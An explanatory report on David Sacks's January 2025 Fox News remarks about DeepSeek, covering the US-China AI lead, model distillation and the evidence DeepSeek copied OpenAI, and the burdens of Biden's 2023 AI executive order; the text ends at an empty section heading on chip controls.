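# David Sacks on Fox News about DeepSeek and US AI policy in 2025

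## The Fox News interview of January 28, 2025

On January 28, 2025, eight days into his job as White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, David Sacks spoke to Fox News about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its newest model had helped set off a crash in American technology shares the day before. Sacks said that the United States was three to six months ahead of China and that American AI companies had grown complacent. He also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model by drawing on the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

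### Sacks, DeepSeek and the days before

Sacks came to the White House from the technology business. He had been chief operating officer of PayPal and had founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosted the popular podcast *All-In*. In June 2024 he raised around $12 million for Donald Trump at a fundraiser in his San Francisco home.

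Trump announced on December 5, 2024, that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and crypto. Fortune (2024) reported that the position was new. Its formal title was special adviser for AI and crypto, though the press mostly wrote "AI czar". Sacks held the post until March 2026 as a special government employee, a status that limits the holder to 130 days of work a year and requires no Senate confirmation. It also let him keep his business interests, which critics objected to from the start.

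By the time Sacks spoke to Fox, the administration had already begun to change course on AI. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI safety order that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The next day he announced Stargate, which Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025) describe in *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* as a private investment of up to $500 billion in data centers and the power to run them. On January 23 he signed his own AI order. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), its stated aim was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it gave Sacks and other advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

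DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, according to the Value the Markets news story *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, the day of Trump's inauguration.

R1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Given a hard algebra problem, such a model may write pages of intermediate steps, dropping one approach and starting again, before it states a result. This takes more computing per question but considerably improves performance on mathematics and programming. OpenAI had made the approach famous with o1, which it first offered to the public in September 2024.

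R1 is also an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run or modify it. OpenAI kept the weights of o1 private and sold access to the model.

R1's low cost frightened investors. DeepSeek, the company that made it, had used fewer and less powerful chips than its American rivals and had spent far less money, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. The American AI industry had been spending on the assumption that better models need ever more compute (the computing capacity for training and running them). If DeepSeek could manage with less, the whole industry might soon need fewer chips. On Monday, January 27, with DeepSeek's app at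 the top of Apple's download chart, the Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3%. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for leading AI models, fell about 17% and lost close to $600 billion in market value, which Quanta Magazine noted was the largest single-day loss any company had ever had.

Sacks responded the same Monday with a post on X about regulation. He wrote that R1 showed that the AI race "will be very competitive" and that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". The order, he said, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added, "I'm confident in the U.S. but we can't be complacent."

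A strong Chinese model is a reason to worry about anything that slows American companies down, but it isn't evidence that the Biden order had done so. The post didn't mention any product that the order had delayed. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, also called DeepSeek a wake-up call that weekend, but he wanted tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

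### Which show, and on what day

The interview aired on Tuesday, January 28, on "The Story", Martha MacCallum's weekday afternoon show on Fox News. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* gives the show and the day, and Firstpost reported on January 29 that Sacks had spoken "on Tuesday". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, puts the appearance on Wednesday, but its article embeds a clip that an X user had posted on January 28, and Fortune (2025) had a story about the interview online by 10:26 on Wednesday morning, hours before that day's show.

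No record has turned up of an interview with Sacks on "Sunday Morning Futures", Maria Bartiromo's Fox News show, in the first three months of 2025. The White House's *SUNDAY SHOWS* releases and Fox's video pages name other guests, including JD Vance, Scott Bessent and Trump, for February 2, 16 and 23 and March 2 and 9. These lists are incomplete, and there are none for January 26, February 9 or March 16, 23 and 30. Sacks was on Bartiromo's weekday show, "Mornings with Maria", on June 20, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025), and anyone who remembers him warning her about China that year may be thinking of that appearance.

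### The lead over China

Sacks said no when asked whether the United States had already fallen behind. He told Fox that America had "somewhere between a three and six month lead" on the Chinese companies, but that they were "hot on our heels" and catching up very fast. The lead here means how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones.

The one reason he gave for the figure was that R1 was "basically comparable in capabilities" to o1, which "came out about four months ago". If China's best model in January matched what America's best could do in September, China was about four months behind, and three to six months is a sensible range around that. He cited no test scores in the published quotations.

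The number depends heavily on which version of o1 is used. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full version in early December. Counting from the preview to R1 gives Sacks's four months. Counting from the full version gives less than seven weeks, which is below his range, and DeepSeek's own comparison was with a December version of o1. However, OpenAI had also shown results from o1's successor, o3, before Christmas, which suggests a longer lead, though the public could not yet use o3. "Three to six months" was therefore a reasonable rough estimate of something nobody could measure well, and Sacks presented it as an estimate, introducing it with "I think we basically have."

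### Chips and data centers

If DeepSeek could do so much with so little, why should America spend hundreds of billions on data centers? Investors had been asking this since Monday, and it was awkward for an administration that had announced Stargate only a week earlier. (Fox's write-up calls Stargate a $100 billion initiative. That was the sum its backers promised to start spending at once, out of the $500 billion.)

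Sacks acknowledged that DeepSeek "has shown new ways for AI models to be efficient" and said he expected American companies to learn and adopt those techniques. But he said "there are still great advantages to having a lot of chips", and that companies would still want to scale compute and would need data centers to do it. He wanted the government to make data centers easier to build, and according to MRC Free Speech America, he also stressed reliable and efficient energy.

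The reasoning behind this is stronger than it appears in the brief quotations. DeepSeek had described many of its techniques in public, so other companies could learn and use them. If a new technique doubles what each chip can do, a company with 100,000 chips gains more in absolute terms than a company with 10,000. On that view, R1 would put pressure on American companies' prices but might improve their capabilities. The argument doesn't settle how much an additional chip is worth once models are already good, which investors had suddenly become unsure about. Sacks's statement that scale still mattered was an assertion about the future of the technology, and most of the American industry held the same position.

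Fox also reported that Trump had left another Biden executive order in force, despite the week's talk of sweeping away Biden's AI policy. Biden had signed that order shortly before he left office, and it aimed to build large data centers and clean power to supply them.

### Complacency, regulation and risk

"I think that our AI companies got a little distracted," Sacks told Fox, and "maybe they got a little bit complacent". He said they had not realized how close the Chinese companies were and had "wasted a lot of time on things like DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As evidence, he cited models that produced pictures of a black George Washington.

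That example is real and comes from Gemini, Google's AI model, which in early 2024 generated historically absurd images after Google had tried to make its pictures of people more diverse. But it involved one company's embarrassing product, and Sacks was using it to explain why the US lead had narrowed. He gave no estimate of how much time or money any company had diverted from research to diversity work. By his own account, the company that R1 had just caught up with was OpenAI, not Google. His complaint that companies had underestimated their Chinese competitors is more plausible, and the fall in share prices suggests that investors had underestimated them too, though he was again giving an impression.

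Sacks advised the companies to be "scrappy" and concentrate on the competition. He credited Trump with calling DeepSeek a wake-up call, a remark Nolan (2025) had reported that morning in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*. Trump's tone was more positive than Sacks's, as he had also welcomed faster and cheaper AI methods.

MRC Free Speech America reported part of the interview that Fox's own article left out. MacCallum's show played a 2023 clip in which Elon Musk said there was at least a slight chance that AI would kill everyone. Sacks replied that AI was a powerful technology that could have military applications, and that this was why America had to beat China to it. This answer is common in Washington, but it is an odd response to Musk, who was worried about what AI itself might do. Winning a race to build AI does not obviously reduce that danger, and Sacks did not say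 how to handle it once the race was won.

He then returned to Monday's theme, saying that the 2023 Biden order had "imposed over 100 pages of burdens and regulations on our AI companies" and that its drafters seemed to have imagined "a world without global competition". He said China would win if America hamstrung its companies. Fox's article mentions only one of those burdens, a requirement that some developers share their safety test results with the federal government. Sacks again did not name any company that the order had held back.

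Sacks also warned ordinary users that if they downloaded the DeepSeek app, "your data will go back to China". This is true of the app, which sends what users type to DeepSeek's servers, but people can run R1's published weights on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. Asked whether the United States should restrict its technology ties with China, he said only that it was possible. The National Security Council was already "looking into" DeepSeek's implications for national security, according to Li_Dan (2025), in *US Examines National Security Impacts of DeepSeek*, and on January 29 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI.

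### The accusation of distillation

The most widely reported part of the interview began when the host asked whether DeepSeek might have stolen American intellectual property. Sacks replied, "It's possible," according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com. He then described a technique called distillation, "which you're going to hear a lot about".

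Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Sacks said "parent" where researchers usually say "teacher", but his explanation was otherwise fair for television. According to 404 Media, which has the fullest version, he said the student asks the parent a great many questions, "just like a human would learn", except that an AI can ask millions of them. He said this lets the student "mimic the reasoning process" of the parent and "suck the knowledge" out of it. He also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI's models, and that he did not think OpenAI was very happy about it.

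Sacks was nearly certain about distillation but committed himself to very little about theft, and much of the coverage treated the two claims as one. The difference matters because distillation is a standard method that AI developers often use on their own models. Whether it amounts to theft depends on who owns the model being distilled and on what terms the developer had access to it. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to distill its models to build their own. Breaking those terms may be wrong, and may be grounds for a lawsuit, without being theft in the ordinary sense.

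Sacks did not describe the evidence, as Fortune and Firstpost both noted. His widely quoted sentence also did not make clear whose evidence it was. Fortune took him to mean that OpenAI had it, which is a natural reading given his next remark about OpenAI's displeasure, but as a White House adviser he might also have been referring to something the government knew.

Sacks made one testable prediction, that over the next few months the leading American companies would be "taking steps to try and prevent distillation", and that this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". The second part is much bolder than the first. Companies can easily take steps, but the steps may not work, because queries used to train a student model can look a lot like any other customer's.

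When Fox asked OpenAI for a response, a spokesperson said that companies based in China, "and others", were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies". The spokesperson said OpenAI already took countermeasures, including "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models", and considered it critically important to work closely with the US government to protect the most capable models.

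Fox presented OpenAI's statement as an answer to Sacks's allegations, but it neither confirms nor denies them. It does not mention DeepSeek, and its general complaint does not depend on R1. It does suggest that some of what Sacks predicted for the coming months was already under way when he spoke. OpenAI was more specific with the *Financial Times*. According to Gizmodo, it told the paper that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer reporters' questions on Wednesday, the first day of China's long Lunar New Year holiday.

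## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's models? The evidence from 2025

Sacks told Fox that a student model could ask its parent millions of questions and so "mimic the reasoning process". This is a fair description of how developers copy one language model from another, except that the developers send the questions, store the parent's answers and then train the student on them. How much the student can learn depends on what the parent returns, and o1 returned much less than Sacks implied.

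### How distillation works

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The researchers, all at Google, wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network to a small one that needed less computing power. A trained network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and even the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A small network that learns the ratios between these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

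To get the probabilities, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$ and converts the scores:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. Training then adjusts the student to minimize a loss with two parts:

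$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \alpha\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct answer, and the superscripts give the temperature. $H$ is the cross-entropy, $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$, which for a given $a$ is lowest when $b$ equals $a$. So the first term is lowest when the student matches the teacher, and the second when it matches the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small $\alpha$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

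The gain can be large. On a test set of handwritten digits, their big network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the big one's probabilities. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted one number, its bias for the digit 3.

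A language model does the same thing with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. A developer who owns the teacher can read off all these numbers. A customer who buys answers through an API, the channel by which other companies' software uses a model, gets the word "Canberra" and at best the probabilities of a few alternatives. The customer can still train a student, but with a simpler loss:

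$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The question is $x$, and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the teacher's written answer. The student learns to predict each token from the question and the tokens before it, just as language models learn from any other text. The customer can detect Sydney's 6% probability only by asking often enough to sometimes get that wrong answer. Sacks's "millions of questions" makes sense because a large number of answers can partly make up for the missing probabilities.

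### What o1 kept hidden

Customers could not collect o1's raw reasoning by asking more questions, because OpenAI did not show it to them. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the reasoning. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary. API customers received only the final answer, although they also paid for the hidden tokens.

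This severely limits anyone trying to copy a reasoning model. On a hard competition problem, o1 might generate thousands of tokens of attempts and corrections, then show only a tidy half-page solution. A student model trained on such solutions learns to write them, but it gets no examples of the search that produced them. The final answers are still useful as an answer key and for teaching facts and style. But OpenAI withheld the "reasoning process" that Sacks described. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without such reasoning, had no hidden output, so a competitor could copy everything it wrote.

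### What DeepSeek distilled openly

DeepSeek openly distilled its own reasoning model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples. The smaller models were versions of two open-weight models, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from Meta.

About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The team had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept the correct attempts, except those that were hard to read or mixed languages. The other 200,000 samples included writing, translation and factual questions, and came partly from the training data of V3, DeepSeek's earlier chat model. The students then trained on this text for two or three passes, using only the simple text loss.

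| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
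| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and MATH-500 both test mathematics. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. "1.5B" means 1.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. That student model beat GPT-4o in mathematics by a wide margin but was well behind in science and programming.

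Sacks was right that distillation is powerful, and his figure of "millions" of questions was, if anything, too high. Distillation is also cheap. The samples total about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek put the cost of generating them at roughly $10,000 in chip rental. At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, the same amount of text would have cost about $260,000, and the buyer would not have seen most of it.

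R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek built before R1, got to nearly the same place without any examples of reasoning. Its training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

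$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. (This leaves out a second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.) Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own steps.

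R1-Zero is many times larger than any of the students, so the fairest comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning is at 32 billion parameters, where distillation scored 72.6% on AIME and reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A small developer with access to a good teacher's reasoning should therefore use it. But a company with a strong enough base model and enough chips can train a reasoning model without a teacher, and R1-Zero is the main reason to think DeepSeek did.

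### OpenAI text in the training data

DeepSeek has acknowledged that its training data included text from OpenAI's models. R1 and R1-Zero both started from V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company wrote that it had used only ordinary web pages and e-books. It added that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

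This fits what users had noticed in December 2024, that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. By then the web contained so much of ChatGPT's writing that any large collection of web pages would have included some. Neither fact shows that DeepSeek deliberately collected it.

DeepSeek says V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. If that is right, the OpenAI text in the base model's training data came from GPT-4o and its predecessors, not o1.

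### Whether DeepSeek copied on purpose

In January OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. It was more cautious in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), where it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". It released no logs or examples with either statement, so nobody outside the company could check the claims.

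Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen individuals taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API in the fall of 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The sources said the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or could mean that the group had got around limits on how much data it could obtain. Microsoft declined to comment.

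The timing is suggestive, since V3 came out in December and R1 in January. If the report is accurate, somebody was collecting OpenAI's answers in bulk, and training a model is the obvious reason to do that. But the link to DeepSeek was only a belief, and Bloomberg's sources did not say which OpenAI models the group queried or what happened to the data. DeepSeek also had ordinary reasons to use the API. *DeepSeek-R1* includes results for GPT-4o and o1-mini, and the team used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in two of its tests. Benchmark runs would probably not look like bulk collection, but they mean that traffic from DeepSeek is not in itself evidence of copying.

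On April 16, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). Its executive summary calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presents the charge as fact. The report cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

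OpenAI told the committee much more than it had said publicly in January. It said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had also used the models to grade answers and filter training data. If true, the extraction would answer the objection that o1's reasoning was hidden, and the grading and filtering would have shaped R1 without leaving any OpenAI text in the training set. But this is one company's account of a competitor, and the public still could not see the supporting logs. The committee's "highly likely" judgment adds little independent support, because Microsoft had passed its findings to OpenAI and OpenAI had testified to the committee. The press reports and the congressional report may therefore all rest on the same few observations.

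DeepSeek answered in September, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It wrote that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of a base model's training, when developers often add their best data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the company had also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

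These denials are narrower than they first appear. The one in the supplement concerns V3-Base, whose data apparently ended in July 2024. Anything that people linked to DeepSeek collected that fall would more likely have gone into later stages of training. The statement to the referees covers those stages, but only for reasoning examples. Neither denial rules out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade or filter data, or that it included their answers among the 200,000 samples on other subjects. In its earlier report on V3, DeepSeek said that one of its own older models generated that kind of data and that people checked it. This answers the question directly, but outsiders cannot verify it either.

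It isn't clear how much the referees saw. A later version of the preprint still says that DeepSeek uploaded its data as an attachment for the review, but it gives the public download address only as "xxx". Scientific American reported that DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand", but he was talking about its algorithms. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher on AI governance called for mandatory documentation of data and independent audits. Either would have done more to settle this dispute than peer review could.

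### How much it contributed

Even if DeepSeek did collect OpenAI's answers on purpose, it would not follow that R1's abilities came from them. Sacks suggested they did when he talked about sucking knowledge out of the parent model.

Between R1-Zero, which had no reasoning examples to imitate, and the finished R1, the AIME mathematics score rose by only about two points. The score on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model answers everyday requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. DeepSeek had added supervised data and more reinforcement learning between the two versions. If that data included OpenAI's answers, they probably did more for R1's handling of everyday requests than for the mathematical ability that had alarmed investors.

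This argument has a weakness. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already gets right sometimes, so R1-Zero depended heavily on its base model, which had been trained on some text from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's early attempts with much smaller base models failed. To address this concern, the team applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when the base model was released, it scored 18.1% against 4.6%.

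That is good evidence that reasoning can improve substantially without o1. It doesn't rule out a contribution from text generated by GPT-4, which was already widespread on the web, and 22.3% is far below 77.9%. Other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method are probably more persuasive. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that the replications suggested DeepSeek had not needed them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the company's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

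Based on the public evidence, OpenAI's models probably contributed little to R1's reasoning. They may have contributed more to its general chat abilities, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much.

### Theft or breach of terms

The case for breach of contract is much simpler than the case for "stealing", the word the House committee used. If DeepSeek trained its models on OpenAI's output, it broke OpenAI's terms of use. If it also used false accounts or tricks to get around access limits, OpenAI could add a claim of fraud. Theft is harder to argue because the same terms give customers ownership of the output they receive, and American copyright law generally doesn't protect text with no human author. OpenAI would have a better argument for theft if DeepSeek had extracted o1's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI never sold and might call a trade secret.

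Many people objected to the complaint because it came from OpenAI. 404 Media pointed out that OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of using its data unfairly and without compensation, which is what writers and publishers had been saying about OpenAI for years. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over this in December 2023. OpenAI responded publicly soon afterward that training on publicly available material is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some uses without permission, and that it lets publishers opt out anyway.

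The charge of hypocrisy weakens the moral case against DeepSeek, though it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did. OpenAI's defense only partly answers the charge. Reading a public web page is different from signing up for a service and then breaking its terms, but many publishers' websites also have terms against scraping. And if learning from other people's text is fair use, DeepSeek could argue that learning from ChatGPT's text is too. OpenAI would then have only its contract to rely on, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in early February 2025 that the company had no plans to sue.

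## The lead over China and the case for deregulation in 2025

Throughout 2025, Sacks argued that R1 showed China was close behind and that, because regulation slowed American companies, the government should remove rules and help them build data centers. Many people agreed about China's position but wanted a different response, above all tighter limits on the chips that Chinese companies could buy.

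### The argument from competition

Sacks never set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones.
2. Falling behind would do great harm and would be hard to reverse.
3. Regulation costs American companies time that their Chinese competitors don't lose.
4. So the government should remove the rules that slow American companies, and help them build data centers and get power.

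Delay does more harm when a country's lead is small. Three months would use up most of a four-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead. Sacks made this point in June 2025 at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. According to CIO Dive, he called it a "fallacy" to think that America's lead was so big that "we could pretty much do whatever we wanted". He again put the lead at three to six months.

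In a December radio interview, Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks explained why second place would be so bad. Developers write software for the platform that most people use, and that software then keeps people on the platform. If China built the biggest platform, the rest of the world might stay on it for a long time. When Hewitt suggested that the leader's advantage might grow exponentially, Sacks said only that this was possible, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

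The best case against regulation is also more modest than what he told Fox in January. He admitted to Hewitt that big technology companies "can always afford to comply" but said that start-ups would suffer. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that the 2023 Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That claim about where the order was leading is much easier to defend than the claim that it had already "hamstrung" anyone.

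The argument lacks an estimate of how much delay regulation causes. A short lead makes each month of delay matter more, but it doesn't follow that a particular rule causes any delay, or that the delay outweighs the rule's benefits. There are enough numbers to make a rough estimate for the 2023 order.

### What the 2023 Biden order required

The order's main demands on AI companies are in section 4.2, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full. They applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. These developers had to tell the government about:

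- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

Until the Commerce Department chose other thresholds, the duties covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. The duties also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster would need at least about 12 days to reach the $10^{26}$ threshold, and in practice closer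 to a month.

DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, was far below that threshold. Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter that the model uses on that token. V3 used about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about one thirtieth of $10^{26}$. An American start-up could have trained the same model without having to report it.

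The order didn't create a licensing system, ban high-risk uses of AI or make companies disclose their training data. A company had to report alarming test results, but the reporting rules didn't stop it from releasing the model.

Commerce's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. CCIA (2024), a trade association that represents large technology companies, called the quarterly schedule "too heavy a burden". It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. But even if Commerce's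 estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees.

The order's reporting requirement is very unlikely to account for even a few weeks of the lead that America had lost by January 2025, though some executives may have held back for fear of what the government would do next. The requirement was already in use, as Commerce had sent developers its first mandatory survey a year earlier. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates to have passed $10^{26}$ operations. Some companies probably had to report before then, because the order also covered planned training, but they could keep training models while they filled in the reports.

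His case is stronger as a forecast. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule that first applied to a handful of giant companies could have come to cover much of the industry. The order did allow for this by directing Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

Sacks was wrong that the drafters had imagined "a world without global competition". One provision required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. A Chinese developer renting American chips would have been an obvious case. In its proposal, Commerce argued that American defense companies would need advanced models "to remain internationally competitive".

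### Complacency and the cost of V3

Sacks had also blamed China's progress on complacency and time wasted on diversity work. If he was right, DeepSeek should have gained ground on something that American companies had neglected. The best-known account of DeepSeek's efficiency from a competitor is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei attributes V3's low cost to engineering, particularly two techniques.

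One technique saves memory by compressing the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the text and fills up the chips' memory. The other technique, called mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many small parts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 18 compared with a conventional model of that size.

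American companies knew about mixture of experts, and they had been cutting costs too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, according to Amodei. There is no sign that diversity programs took engineers away from this kind of work.

Amodei went further and argued that V3's cost was about what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of four each year. After $t$ years, a model that originally cost $C_0$ would then cost

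$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{4^{t}}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote. On this trend, an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, enough to halve the expected cost again, so a cost as little as one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, which is consistent with the trend.

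The factor of four is the weak point. Amodei's team had published an estimate of 1.68 a year in 2020, but that covered only improvements in algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since. With 1.68, the expected saving after a year is only about 3.4 times, and V3 probably beat the trend. Still, whichever rate is used, the popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that American companies spent was wrong, because it set the cost of one training run against the spending of whole companies. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips of its own, worth around $1 billion.

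R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. He thought R1 essentially replicated o1, at a time when this was unusually easy. Developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale for reasoning, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected matching the leaders to get harder as they spent hundreds of millions. If he was right, Sacks's comparison of R1 with o1 made the US lead look shorter than it was. Amodei put V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

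### Chip controls instead of deregulation

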